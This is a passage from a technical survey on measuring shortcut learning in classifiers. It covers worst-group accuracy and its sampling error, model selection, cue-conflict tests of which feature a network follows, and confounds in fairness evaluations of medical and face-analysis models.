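Some of the alternatives use group labels during training, so the scores in the last column may depend on having those labels. All the networks are ResNet-50s, an image model design from 2015, so their scores are weak evidence about the large general-purpose models of 2026. Researchers still run the older text tests on language models. For example, *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) uses CivilComments and MultiNLI to study what happens when people choose a prompt by its worst-group accuracy.

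Ordinary training does not give one fixed baseline. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues used it to get 95.6% accuracy on average and 47.2% in the worst group, while Joshi and colleagues got 83.4% and 78.7%. Both teams tuned their networks by worst-group accuracy, so the difference probably comes from the training settings they tried.

### Sampling error and the lowest of several groups

A group's measured accuracy varies with which examples are sampled. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error for a group of *n* examples is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured accuracy. This distance is 17.5 points for 20 examples, 6.8 points for the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, and 3.1 points for the 642 in the test set.

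Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward. Each group's measured accuracy is right on average, but the lowest of several tends to come from a group whose sample happened to include more examples the model gets wrong. When four groups have the same true accuracy, the lowest measured value averages about 1.03 standard errors below it. With four groups of 20 examples and a true accuracy of 80% in each, worst-group accuracy averages about 71%, and in 58% of samples at least one group scores 70% or lower. With 133 examples per group, the average rises to about 76%.

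*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for tests with many groups. Its formula for the expected minimum accuracy subtracts √(2 ln *G*) standard errors, where *G* is the number of groups, and is accurate only when *G* is very large. For four groups of 20 examples each, it would give 65%, which overstates the drop.

The bias shrinks when one group is clearly worse than the rest, because that group then nearly always has the lowest measured accuracy. This difference in bias can reverse a comparison between two models. For example, suppose one model is right on 80% of every group, and another is right on 72% of one group and 95% of the other three. With 20 examples per group, measured worst-group accuracy averages about 71% for the first model and 72% for the second, although the first model's true worst-group accuracy is 8 points higher.

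Sampling error may also account for part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on tests with many groups. Joshi and colleagues found that this gap, averaged over methods, was at most 5 points with four groups and as much as 18 with sixteen. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of tuning for many groups at once. But SpuCoSun has only about 250 test pictures per group, and if all sixteen groups had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 65%. Sampling error could therefore explain only about 5 of the 18 points.

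The identity of the worst group is often uncertain too. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* tested this on CivilComments by bootstrapping (drawing new samples of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed). The group that was worst in the original data stayed worst in fewer than half of the resamples. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports similar uncertainty for coverage, which is how often a set of candidate labels includes the right one. When each group had its own threshold, the group that was most often worst was worst in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups were worst equally often. That paper therefore reports the lowest group's coverage but not which group it was.

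The usual interval also covers only one group at a time. Four independent 95% intervals all contain the true values only about 81% of the time. Widening each to a 98.75% interval restores 95% coverage for all four together, but increases the margin for 20 examples from 17.5 to 22 points. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) deals with much larger collections of groups, where a single correction wide enough for the smallest groups would make the bounds useless for all the others. Its method scales the errors by group size so that small groups don't dominate the correction.

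### Choosing a model by its worst group

This noise can make us choose the wrong model when we select by worst-group accuracy. Suppose one network's true accuracy on waterbirds on land is 80% and another's is 75%, and we test each on its own sample of 20. The worse network will score higher more than a quarter of the time. With samples of 133, this still happens about 15% of the time. Testing both on the same pictures makes this less likely if they tend to fail on the same ones.

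With more candidates, the winner is more likely to have won by luck. Its validation score then overstates its true accuracy, even though taking the minimum across groups, by itself, biases the score downwards. The final measurement therefore needs separate test data. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the expected gain from chance alone when picking from a pool of prompts was 2.9 to 3.5 times as large for worst-group accuracy as for balanced accuracy.

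When data are scarce, it can even be better to choose settings by overall performance. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) simulated a problem in which the settings with the lowest total loss (a measure of error) were not the ones with the lowest loss in the worst group. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning by worst-group loss improved the worst group. With 260, it was unreliable, and for one method it gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss. They advise tuning for the measure you care about if there are enough validation data, and otherwise considering the overall loss.

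Averaging accuracy over the few worst groups is a compromise between using the single worst group and using all of them. Mussard and colleagues made image datasets by redrawing photographs in different artistic styles, with a typical style for each class. They chose training settings by average accuracy on the three worst groups, then measured accuracy on the single worst group in the test data. With 64 groups, this gave better results than choosing by the single worst group on five of six datasets, in one case 94.2% compared with 84.2%. With 16 groups, it did better on only three of six. Choosing by overall accuracy also did better than choosing by the single worst group on four of six datasets at 64 groups, though some of these differences are within the error bars.

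*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* reports that its smoothed versions of the minimum ranked prompts more repeatably, but only because they ranked them almost as the mean did. This problem matters less for Mussard and colleagues, who checked their choices against the true target, but it means that a stable criterion is not necessarily a good measure of the worst group.

Pooling groups also reduces noise in the accuracy estimate. The two conflicting groups in the Waterbirds validation set contain 599 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points at 80% accuracy. But 466 of these pictures show landbirds on water, so a failure confined to waterbirds on land would mostly be hidden in the pooled accuracy.

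Repeated splits help with a different kind of noise, which comes from the chance assignment of examples to sets. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which evaluates methods for learning from people's preferences, uses 100 splits. It finds the worst group within each split and each random seed, then averages. It also widens its intervals because the splits share data and so are not independent.

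The estimate of worst-group accuracy depends on whether we combine the predictions before or after taking the minimum. Consider four groups of 100 examples, each with a true accuracy of 80%. If we split each group into five parts of 20, take the lowest group accuracy in each part, and average the five minima, we get about 71%. If we combine all 100 predictions per group first and then take the minimum, we get about 76%, although neither procedure adds examples of a rare group.

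### What group labels add to model selection

Methods that try to remove shortcuts depend heavily on tuning. Joshi and colleagues found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings. *Just Train Twice* needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them to tune it. A method described as needing no group labels still needs some if its tuning depends on them.

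Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured how much the labels contribute. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In one experiment they used different validation scores to decide when to stop training, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of an oracle that always picks the best stopping point. None of the scores below uses group labels. The average is over six datasets, including CelebA and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays:

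| Stop when this score is highest | Average loss | Loss on CelebA | Loss on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worst class | 1.8 points | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy averaged over classes | 2.7 points | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Overall AUROC | 8.4 points | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 18.6 | 30.9 |

*Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* reported losses of over 20 points when researchers selected models by overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues show that most of such a loss comes from using a poor score, not from lacking group labels. Group labels in the *training* set, however, greatly helped methods designed to use them, though they did nothing for methods that ignore them.

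Worst-class accuracy probably works so well because many of these datasets have a rare class. A network that does poorly on blond people in general will have low worst-class accuracy and will also do poorly on blond men. But worst-class accuracy can miss a pure shortcut. If Models A and B from the earlier example each have the same accuracy in both classes, worst-class accuracy on the 95% aligned data is 96.05% for both, although Model A fails on most conflicting examples. Worst-class accuracy is useful for choosing between models because it needs only class labels, but it cannot replace feature labels in a test for shortcuts.

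Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy rises with accuracy on a group-balanced dataset but is *negatively* correlated with worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right. For example, the CelebA network of Liu and colleagues recognised 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men. It rarely called anyone else blond, so about 81% of its "blond" predictions on the test set were right. Suppose another network recognised 90% of blond people of either gender and was right about 93% of everyone else. Its worst-group accuracy would be higher, at 90%, but its precision on the blond class would be lower, at 66%, because people who are not blond greatly outnumber those who are. In medical diagnosis, the extra errors would be false alarms. Yang and colleagues warn against judging a model by worst-group accuracy alone.

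### How many labels are enough

Measuring a group's accuracy to within 5 points takes about 246 examples of that group if the true accuracy is 80%. A margin of 10 points takes 62. Finding the examples can take the most work. At the Waterbirds training proportions, someone labelling the backgrounds of randomly chosen pictures would have to label about 21,000 to find 246 waterbirds on land. If the class labels already exist, they can label only the waterbirds and will need about 4,900. With a fixed labelling budget, each added group also makes the estimates less precise, as *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* points out.

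Choosing a model sometimes takes far fewer group-labelled examples than measuring its accuracy in each group. LaBonte and colleagues refit a network's last layer on examples where two versions of the network disagree. Their method still performed well when they tuned it with only 1% of the usual group labels (99 examples for CelebA and 6 for Waterbirds). Six examples are too few to measure accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, since six random pictures from the validation set include no waterbird on land about half the time. The method probably did well because it works about equally well across the settings they tried. One cannot assume that of other methods, given how sensitive Joshi and colleagues found them to be to their settings.

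Some recent methods don't use true group labels even to select a model. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) has the model sort examples into groups, then calculates a substitute worst-group accuracy from those groups. The method works in rounds and stops when the substitute falls more than 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) below its best value, where *p* is that best value and *n* is the size of the worst group. This rule ignores drops that sampling error could explain. On one dataset of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the substitute and true worst-group accuracy was only 0.43 (1 would mean the same ranking). The chosen model still reached 93.7% accuracy in its worst group, but ordinary training reached 93.9% there, so a poor choice of model could do little harm.

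Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, also avoid group labels in both training and validation. Their method removes connections from a trained network to break up clusters of examples that seem to share a spurious feature. They report worst-group accuracy competitive with methods that need the labels, but they, too, needed a group label on every test example to measure it.

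## Testing which of several features a model follows

When several features always indicate the same label in training, as shape, size and location did in the pictures of stars and moons, a network's score on similar data cannot show which one it uses. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a test for this situation based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how easily a person can switch between rules for sorting cards.

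Suppose colour, shape and scale (the size of the object) each have three values. Every training picture of class 1 has the first colour, the first shape and the first scale, and classes 2 and 3 follow the same pattern. A network could classify these pictures perfectly by any of the three features, or by a mixture. After training, it classifies pictures with every combination of values. For example, a small blue triangle might have the scale of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3. An answer of 1 then matches the scale, 2 matches the shape and 3 matches the colour. Scimeca and colleagues score the predictions once against each feature, as if that feature were the label.

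### Accuracy by feature

Let there be *K* features with *L* values each. A combination consists of a value *i*(1) for the first feature, *i*(2) for the second, and so on up to *i*(*K*). The accuracy for feature *k* is

acc(*k*) = (1 / *L*ᴷ) × Σ P[*f*(*X*) = *i*(*k*)]

where the sum runs over all *L*ᴷ combinations, *X* is a random picture with the given combination and *f*(*X*) is the network's answer. The published formula has a lower-case *k* in the exponent, which must be a misprint. With three features of three values, it would divide the sum for the first feature by 3 instead of 27, and a network that always followed that feature would score 9 instead of 1.

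A network that follows one feature perfectly scores 1 on that feature and 1/*L* on every other. Scimeca and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short. If the network's answer is always *i*(*k*), every term in the sum for feature *k* is 1, and so is the average. For another feature *m*, a term is 1 if *i*(*m*) equals *i*(*k*) and 0 otherwise. There are *L* ways to choose a value that the two features share, and *L*ᴷ⁻² ways to choose the values of the remaining features. So *L*ᴷ⁻¹ of the *L*ᴷ terms are 1, and the average is 1/*L*. Conversely, a network that scores 1 on a feature always gives that feature's answer, because an average of probabilities can be 1 only if each of them is 1.

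Here is the case of two features, for a network that follows colour. Each cell gives the network's answer and the features that agree with it:

| | Triangle (1) | Square (2) | Ellipse (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1) | 1, both | 1, colour | 1, colour |
| Green (2) | 2, colour | 2, both | 2, colour |
| Blue (3) | 3, colour | 3, colour | 3, both |

The model's predictions agree with colour in all nine cells and with shape in three, so the scores are 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape. The training set contained only the three cells on the diagonal.

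Scores between these extremes are harder to interpret. Suppose a second network answers 3 for every ellipse and otherwise follows colour. It agrees with colour in seven of the nine cells (77.8%) and with shape in five (55.6%). A third network could get the same scores by following colour on a random two thirds of the pictures in every off-diagonal cell and shape on the rest. Only the accuracy in each cell distinguishes the two networks.

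### What three kinds of network followed

Scimeca and colleagues ran the test on DSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes to which they added colour, and UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled for age, gender and ethnicity. They trained three kinds of network ten times each: a fully connected network, the image network ResNet20 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

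On DSprites, with three values per feature, all three networks followed colour by far the most, with scores near 100%. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other features, as the proof predicts. ResNet20 was less extreme, and after colour it favoured scale, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label in training, scale ranked first and the order of the rest stayed the same.

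On UTKFace, with two values per feature, no feature dominated as strongly, but all three kinds of network followed ethnicity most, then gender, then age. They classified new faces perfectly when the three features agreed, yet none of the three scores was high enough to explain this. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature, but a mixture of the labelled features could also produce similar results. For example, a network that followed the majority of the three features would be right whenever they all agreed but would score only 75% on each, because any given feature is in the majority in six of the eight combinations.

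### How far simplicity explains the order

Scimeca and colleagues explain ResNet20's order of preference by the simplicity of the features. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. No general method can compute it, so they used a substitute: the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet20 that could learn a feature's labels with a training error below 1%. This was about 1,200 for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. ResNet20 preferred the four features in the same order, from colour to orientation.

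Theoretical work on random networks connects a function's complexity with a network's preference for it. If we draw a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function *f* is at most about 2^(*b* − *a* × *C*(*f*)), where *C*(*f*) is its complexity and *a* and *b* are constants, with *a* positive. Simple functions would then take up more of the space of possible weights, and training would be more likely to end at one. To check this, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that followed one feature, shifted their weights by varying amounts and retrained them on data where all the features agreed. Networks that followed colour still followed it after large shifts, while the others gradually switched to colour. By this measure the order was colour, shape, scale and orientation, which reverses the earlier order of shape and scale.

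This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four features, one dataset and one kind of network. There are no complexity estimates for the faces, and the substitute measure uses ResNet20 itself, so it may show only that ResNet20 tends to follow the features it learns easily. The inequality also sets only an upper limit, so it makes complex rules rare without making every simple rule common.

A model's preference can also depend on how easily it can extract each feature, not only on how simple the rule is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a feature's *availability* and distinguishes it from how well the feature predicts the label. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each predicted the class equally well. ResNet-18 favoured the larger object, more strongly as the difference in size grew.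 "Use the circle's colour" is about as simple a rule as "use the square's colour", so the number of pixels must have mattered too. This could help explain why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

### Cars with two spurious features

Scimeca and colleagues trained the network on features that all predicted the label perfectly. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied a more realistic case, in which a core feature and two weaker spurious ones predict the label. The task in their dataset, UrbanCars, is to classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. Each car appears against an urban or country background, next to an urban object such as a fire hydrant or a country one such as a cow. Car type, background and object each have two values, which gives eight groups.

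In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only the background conflicts in 4.75%, only the object conflicts in another 4.75%, and both conflict in 0.25%, which is ten pictures per class. The test set is balanced.

One way to see what a network does without a spurious feature is to discard training pictures until that feature no longer predicts the label. Here are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 after such balancing, calculated from the results of Li and colleagues:

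| Training set | Both match | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| Background balanced | 95% | 94% | 56% | 57% |
| Object balanced | 96% | 33% | 96% | 31% |
| Both balanced | 71% | 66% | 71% | 65% |

Balancing the background removed its effect but lowered accuracy from 86% to 56% on images where only the object conflicted. Balancing the object removed its effect but lowered accuracy where only the background conflicted. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole brings up another. Balancing the background also doubled worst-group accuracy from 28% to 56%, so that measure alone would not have shown the drop. They therefore report separate gaps for the background, the object and both together.

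Part of the drop in accuracy may come from having less data. Balancing one feature leaves only about 800 of the 8,000 training pictures, and balancing both leaves about 80, which probably explains the 71% in the last row. However, a method that kept all the pictures and gave more weight to the groups with the highest loss had a similar effect. With background labels alone, accuracy fell to 69% on pictures where only the object conflicted, and with object labels alone, it fell to 64% on pictures where only the background conflicted.

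Li and colleagues found the same pattern in many other methods, but some of the increases they count are tiny. With one method, the background gap grew from 15.3 to 15.8 points. The test set has 1,000 pictures, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same dataset. Half a point is therefore about one picture in the two relevant groups.

The order of preference also changed during ordinary training. Li and colleagues scored the network's predictions against each feature, much as Scimeca and colleagues had done. After one pass through the data, 82.6% of predictions agreed with the background and 60.6% with the object, so a network tested then would have seemed to follow mainly the background. After two passes, both figures were about 71%.

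### Why removing one shortcut can widen another gap

Li and colleagues interpret a wider gap as greater reliance on the other feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that the gap can widen even if the network gives that feature the same weight as before. In the paper's simplified model, each feature adds weight to one of two classes, and the model predicts the class with the larger total. A feature that agrees with the label with probability *p* in training has weight log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

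Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives it a vote of 2.20, and the background and the object each agree 95% of the time, which gives each a vote of 2.94. When only the object conflicts with the label, the correct class wins by 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20. If we make the background random in training, it loses its vote, and the correct class loses by 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74. The object's vote is 2.94 in both cases. The network was right about these pictures in the first case only because the background's vote cancelled the object's.

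When both spurious features conflict, the margin is 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.68, and removing the background raises it to −0.74. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more spurious features can never lower worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. This fits the UrbanCars results, where balancing the background helped the worst group and hurt another.

Alavi also tested this on photographs by adding a watermark to the Waterbirds images as a second spurious feature. Making the background random in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark conflicted. Making both the background and the watermark random gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%.

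Group accuracies alone can't show whether reliance on the second feature has grown. Testing this requires pairs of pictures that differ in one feature. *Inference Dynamics* makes such pairs for UrbanCars by replacing the background, removing the object, or both, while leaving the car unchanged.

### A watermark on ImageNet, and newer models

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to train and test image models. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. Ordinary validation therefore could not show how much a watermark could change a network's answers.

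Adding a transparent Chinese watermark to every validation picture lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average across the models tested, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons, however, rose by 40 points, or 20 of the 50 carton pictures. The average probability it gave to "carton" over all pictures rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the 26.7-point fall probably came from mistakes other than predicting "carton", perhaps because the watermark made some objects harder to recognise. The wording also mattered, since a watermark of six Chinese numerals lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6.1 points.

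These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Even in the original test, versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points, although their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16. *SwordBench* (2026) uses watermarks to test CLIP and two other general-purpose image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. But its training pictures carry the name of their class as a watermark, to make the classifiers more sensitive to it, so it shows little about how the models behave without such training.

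Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested 40 open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They define reliance on a feature as the error rate after an edit that makes the feature misleading, minus the error rate under a matched control. For text, the misleading edit pastes in a false statement that a visible object is absent, and the control pastes in a true statement that it is present. Both statements cover part of the picture, so the effect of covering it largely cancels, unlike in the ImageNet test. For scene context, they erase an object, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask whether the object is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated object that is also absent from the edited picture.

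How much a model relied on text was a poor guide to how much it relied on context. Among 18 models, the rank correlation between the two was −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20. But a similar edit, which pasted in the name of an absent object, predicted well which models real handwritten stickers would mislead, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for nine models that Mohammad and Younis had not used to design the measure. They also found that the best model for a task can depend on how often a feature misleads.

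### Limits of the method

Testing a network on images with conflicting features shows which feature it follows, but its accuracy on ordinary images may depend more on another. In a 2019 experiment, researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and networks trained on ImageNet mostly chose the class that matched the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one feature at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, which destroys local shape. With a more modern training recipe, it kept 62% after the shuffling.

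The older experiment's result is also a ratio, which hides how well the network recognises either feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. Reporting accuracy separately for each feature avoids this problem.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with three values each make 59,049 combinations. Measuring accuracy on each to within 10 points, without already knowing roughly how high it is, would take about 96 pictures per combination, or 5.7 million in total. Measuring accuracy by feature takes far fewer, since a few hundred pictures with randomly chosen combinations are enough to estimate the average to within about 5 points, however many features there are. But the network could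 fail every time on one combination without the average revealing it.

Changing one feature at a time takes less work and is sometimes enough. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial spurious features, such as a coloured tint and a border. The effects of changing each feature alone predicted accuracy in all 16 groups almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). With eight such features, though, changing one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers detected none of the features in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the class scores detected all eight. Recording the scores as well as the answers is therefore safer.

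Some combinations of features don't occur in nature. The dSprites dataset contains every combination of its features because a program drew the images, but there are no photographs of six-year-olds with full beards. An image generator could make such a picture, but a network might misclassify it because it looks unlike anything in the training data, not because the network relies on one feature rather than the other.

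An order of preference measured when all features predict the label equally well may not hold when they don't. Hermann and colleagues made two artificial features, one that agreed with the label 90% of the time and one that agreed 85% of the time. When they made the less predictive feature's signal 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks did so to a greater degree. So the preference for an available feature can persist when it is slightly less predictive, but how much less predictive it can be depends on the network and on the difference in availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises with a feature's correlation with the label. The colour-first order from DSprites would need to be tested again on data where, for example, colour matched the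 label 70% of the time and shape 95%.

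## When a gap between groups is evidence of a shortcut

An experimenter who controls every feature can observe which one a network follows. With ordinary photographs or medical records, researchers usually have only a validation set and a table of group accuracies, so they have to infer the shortcut from the gap. The inference has three premises:

1. The model's measured accuracy is higher in an aligned group than in a conflicting group of the same class.
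2. The difference is too large to be sampling error.
3. Apart from the spurious feature, the two groups contain the same kinds of example.

If all three are true, the model relies on the spurious feature. To see why, let *u* stand for everything in an input except that feature. If *u* has the same distribution in both groups, the gap is the average, over *u*, of the change in correctness when only the feature changes. The gap can be nonzero only if changing the feature alone changes the model's answer for some inputs.

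A difference in accuracy between backgrounds need not come from a shortcut, because a background can also make a bird hard to see. But in the Waterbirds results of Liu and colleagues, accuracy was lower on water for landbirds and lower on land for waterbirds. If water only made birds harder to see, accuracy would have been lower on water for both classes.

The weakest premise is that the groups are otherwise alike. It holds approximately for the composite pictures in Waterbirds, but we cannot assume it holds for CelebA's unaltered photographs. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that comparing performance with and without a suspected feature cannot confirm a shortcut, because the two sets of examples may differ in other ways.

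### Other causes of a gap

Ruling out sampling error takes some care when one patient contributes several images. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled race labels among patients so that the groups differed only by chance. A test that treated every X-ray as independent showed a "significant" difference in false positive rates 52% of the time. When they resampled whole patients, the rate fell to 5%.

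Different disease rates can produce an accuracy gap between groups when accuracy is calculated over people with and without the disease together. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across groups of patients whose disease rates ranged from 8% to 61%. A model that correctly identifies 60% of people with the disease and 95% of people without it would be 92% accurate at the lowest of those rates and 74% accurate at the highest. Measuring accuracy separately for people with and without the disease removes this effect.

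In CelebA, wrong hair labels could produce a gap, just as wrong gender labels could. Suppose the annotators had marked 1% of the people who aren't blond as blond. In the test set, that would be about 76 men and 99 women. The men would make up 42% of the 180 "blond men", but the women only 4% of the 2,480 "blond women". A network that judged hair perfectly would then score about 58% on blond men and 96% on blond women, a gap nearly as large as the 42 points Liu and colleagues measured. But so much label noise is unlikely, because the best method in the comparison by Joshi and colleagues reached at least 91% in every CelebA group. If another network does well on the same pictures, wrong labels and hard pictures probably don't explain most of the first network's errors.

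Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's expected error into three parts. *Noise* (*N*) is the error that even the best possible prediction from the inputs would leave. *Bias* (*B*) arises where the typical model, meaning the majority vote of models trained on different samples, disagrees with that best prediction. *Variance* (*V*) arises where individual models depart from the majority vote. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

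|(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

A shortcut that every training run learns increases the bias, but so does using a model that is too simple for one group's data. Having few training examples of a group can increase the variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap only by using additional information or by predicting worse than the best possible model. Resampling the training data gives an estimate of the variance, but noise and bias are hard to estimate for inputs as complex as images.

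Chen and colleagues test whether a shortage of examples explains a gap by retraining a model on samples of increasing size and extrapolating each group's error. Group sizes alone are a poor guide. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found no consistent relation between how rare a group was in pre-training and how much a model improved when fine-tuning included more of that group. Scarcity is also hard to separate from a shortcut based on a spurious feature, because a shortage of conflicting examples makes the shortcut work so well in training.

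Groups can also differ in where their examples come from. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers and compared their AUROC between race groups. The difference was significant for 40 classifiers over all patients, but for none within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. Each hospital had contributed a different mix of race groups, so part of the apparent race difference was probably a difference between hospitals. AUROC also differed by type of insurance for 59 classifiers within hospitals, but for none once the researchers compared patients of similar age. However, the comparisons within age bands used smaller groups, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

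A gap can also arise because the model uses a shortcut that nobody labelled. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) notes that non-demographic shortcuts can cause differences in performance between demographic groups. If a network treated pacemakers as a sign of heart disease, and more men than women had pacemakers, its error rates could differ by sex even if it did not use sex itself.

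The Gender Shades study tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of parliamentarians and found the highest error rates for women with dark skin, but hair length complicates the explanation. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out that almost none of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair. They trained two networks that made a similar pattern of errors on a replica of the test. They then generated sets of eight artificial faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, keeping other characteristics roughly the same. On these faces, skin tone had a negligible effect, but both networks made more errors on women with shorter hair. The researchers did not test the commercial systems on these faces, so the cause of the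 original errors remains uncertain.

Testing only examples that are alike in other respects removes some of these problems but can hide real differences. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of poor lighting, which harms face detection more for people with darker skin. A test with only well-lit pictures would miss this. For conclusive evidence, they recommend testing each group under a range of conditions.

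Selection bias is harder to deal with, because the validation set has no record of the missing examples. If doctors order X-rays early for one group of patients and only at an advanced stage of disease for another, a model will detect more of the cases in the second group even if it has no shortcut, because advanced disease is easier to see. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that both group comparisons and the statistical tests meant to improve on them can be misleading on such data without explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

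### Reliance without a gap

A model can also rely on a feature without showing a gap between groups. For example, a network might recognise birds in close-ups but rely on the background when the bird is small. If all the validation pictures in which the background conflicts with the bird happen to be close-ups, the network can be right in all four groups, but it will still classify a distant gull in front of a forest as a landbird.

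The choice of measure can hide a gap too. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If a network adds the same amount to the waterbird score of every picture with water in it, the order among those pictures stays the same, and so does the AUROC within each background. But the network makes more errors when the background conflicts with the bird.

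Lotfinia and colleagues found a pattern like this for race. Within each hospital, AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but false positive rates did for 107 of the 117 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The group with the fewest false positives was also the one with the most missed findings more often than expected by chance. The gap in false positive rates also appeared when the classifiers used an image encoder with random weights, so it does not depend on what an encoder learned in pre-training. A shortcut could shift the scores this way, but so could real differences between the patients, and the study does not identify the cause.

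### Why the best possible model can have unequal accuracy

Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness, because a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will usually perform differently in each. Here is a small example with a blood test. In both groups, 10% of people with a low result and 80% of people with a high result have the disease. The groups differ only in how common high results are:

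| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low result | 800 people, 80 with the disease | 400 people, 40 with the disease |
| High result | 200 people, 160 with the disease | 600 people, 480 with the disease |
| Sick people the model detects | 160 of 240 (67%) | 480 of 520 (92%) |
| Healthy people the model flags | 40 of 760 (5%) | 120 of 480 (25%) |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 84% |

The most accurate rule is to predict disease whenever the result is high. Knowing a person's group would not improve it, since a given result implies the same chance of disease in both groups. Yet the model detects far more of the sick people in group B than in the other group, and wrongly flags far more of the healthy ones. A Waterbirds network shows the same pattern of errors when it predicts "waterbird" too readily on water. There, the pattern is good evidence of a shortcut only because the birds in front of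 the two backgrounds are similar. In the blood-test example, one could equalize the error rates by predicting less accurately for some people, and a better test might reduce the gaps.

What the analyst should hold fixed when comparing groups depends on the causes of the difference. Pfohl and colleagues describe several cases with causal graphs:

- Under *covariate shift*, the inputs differ between groups but have the same relation to the outcome, as in the blood-test example. For a model that does not receive group membership as an input, comparing people with the same inputs removes the gap.
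- Under *label shift*, the disease produces the same inputs in both groups but is more common in one. Comparing people with the same disease status removes the gap, again if the model does not receive group membership.
- If the relation between inputs and outcome itself differs between groups, neither comparison is enough in general. For a model that makes the best possible use of both the inputs and group membership, comparing people with the same predicted risk still removes the gap.

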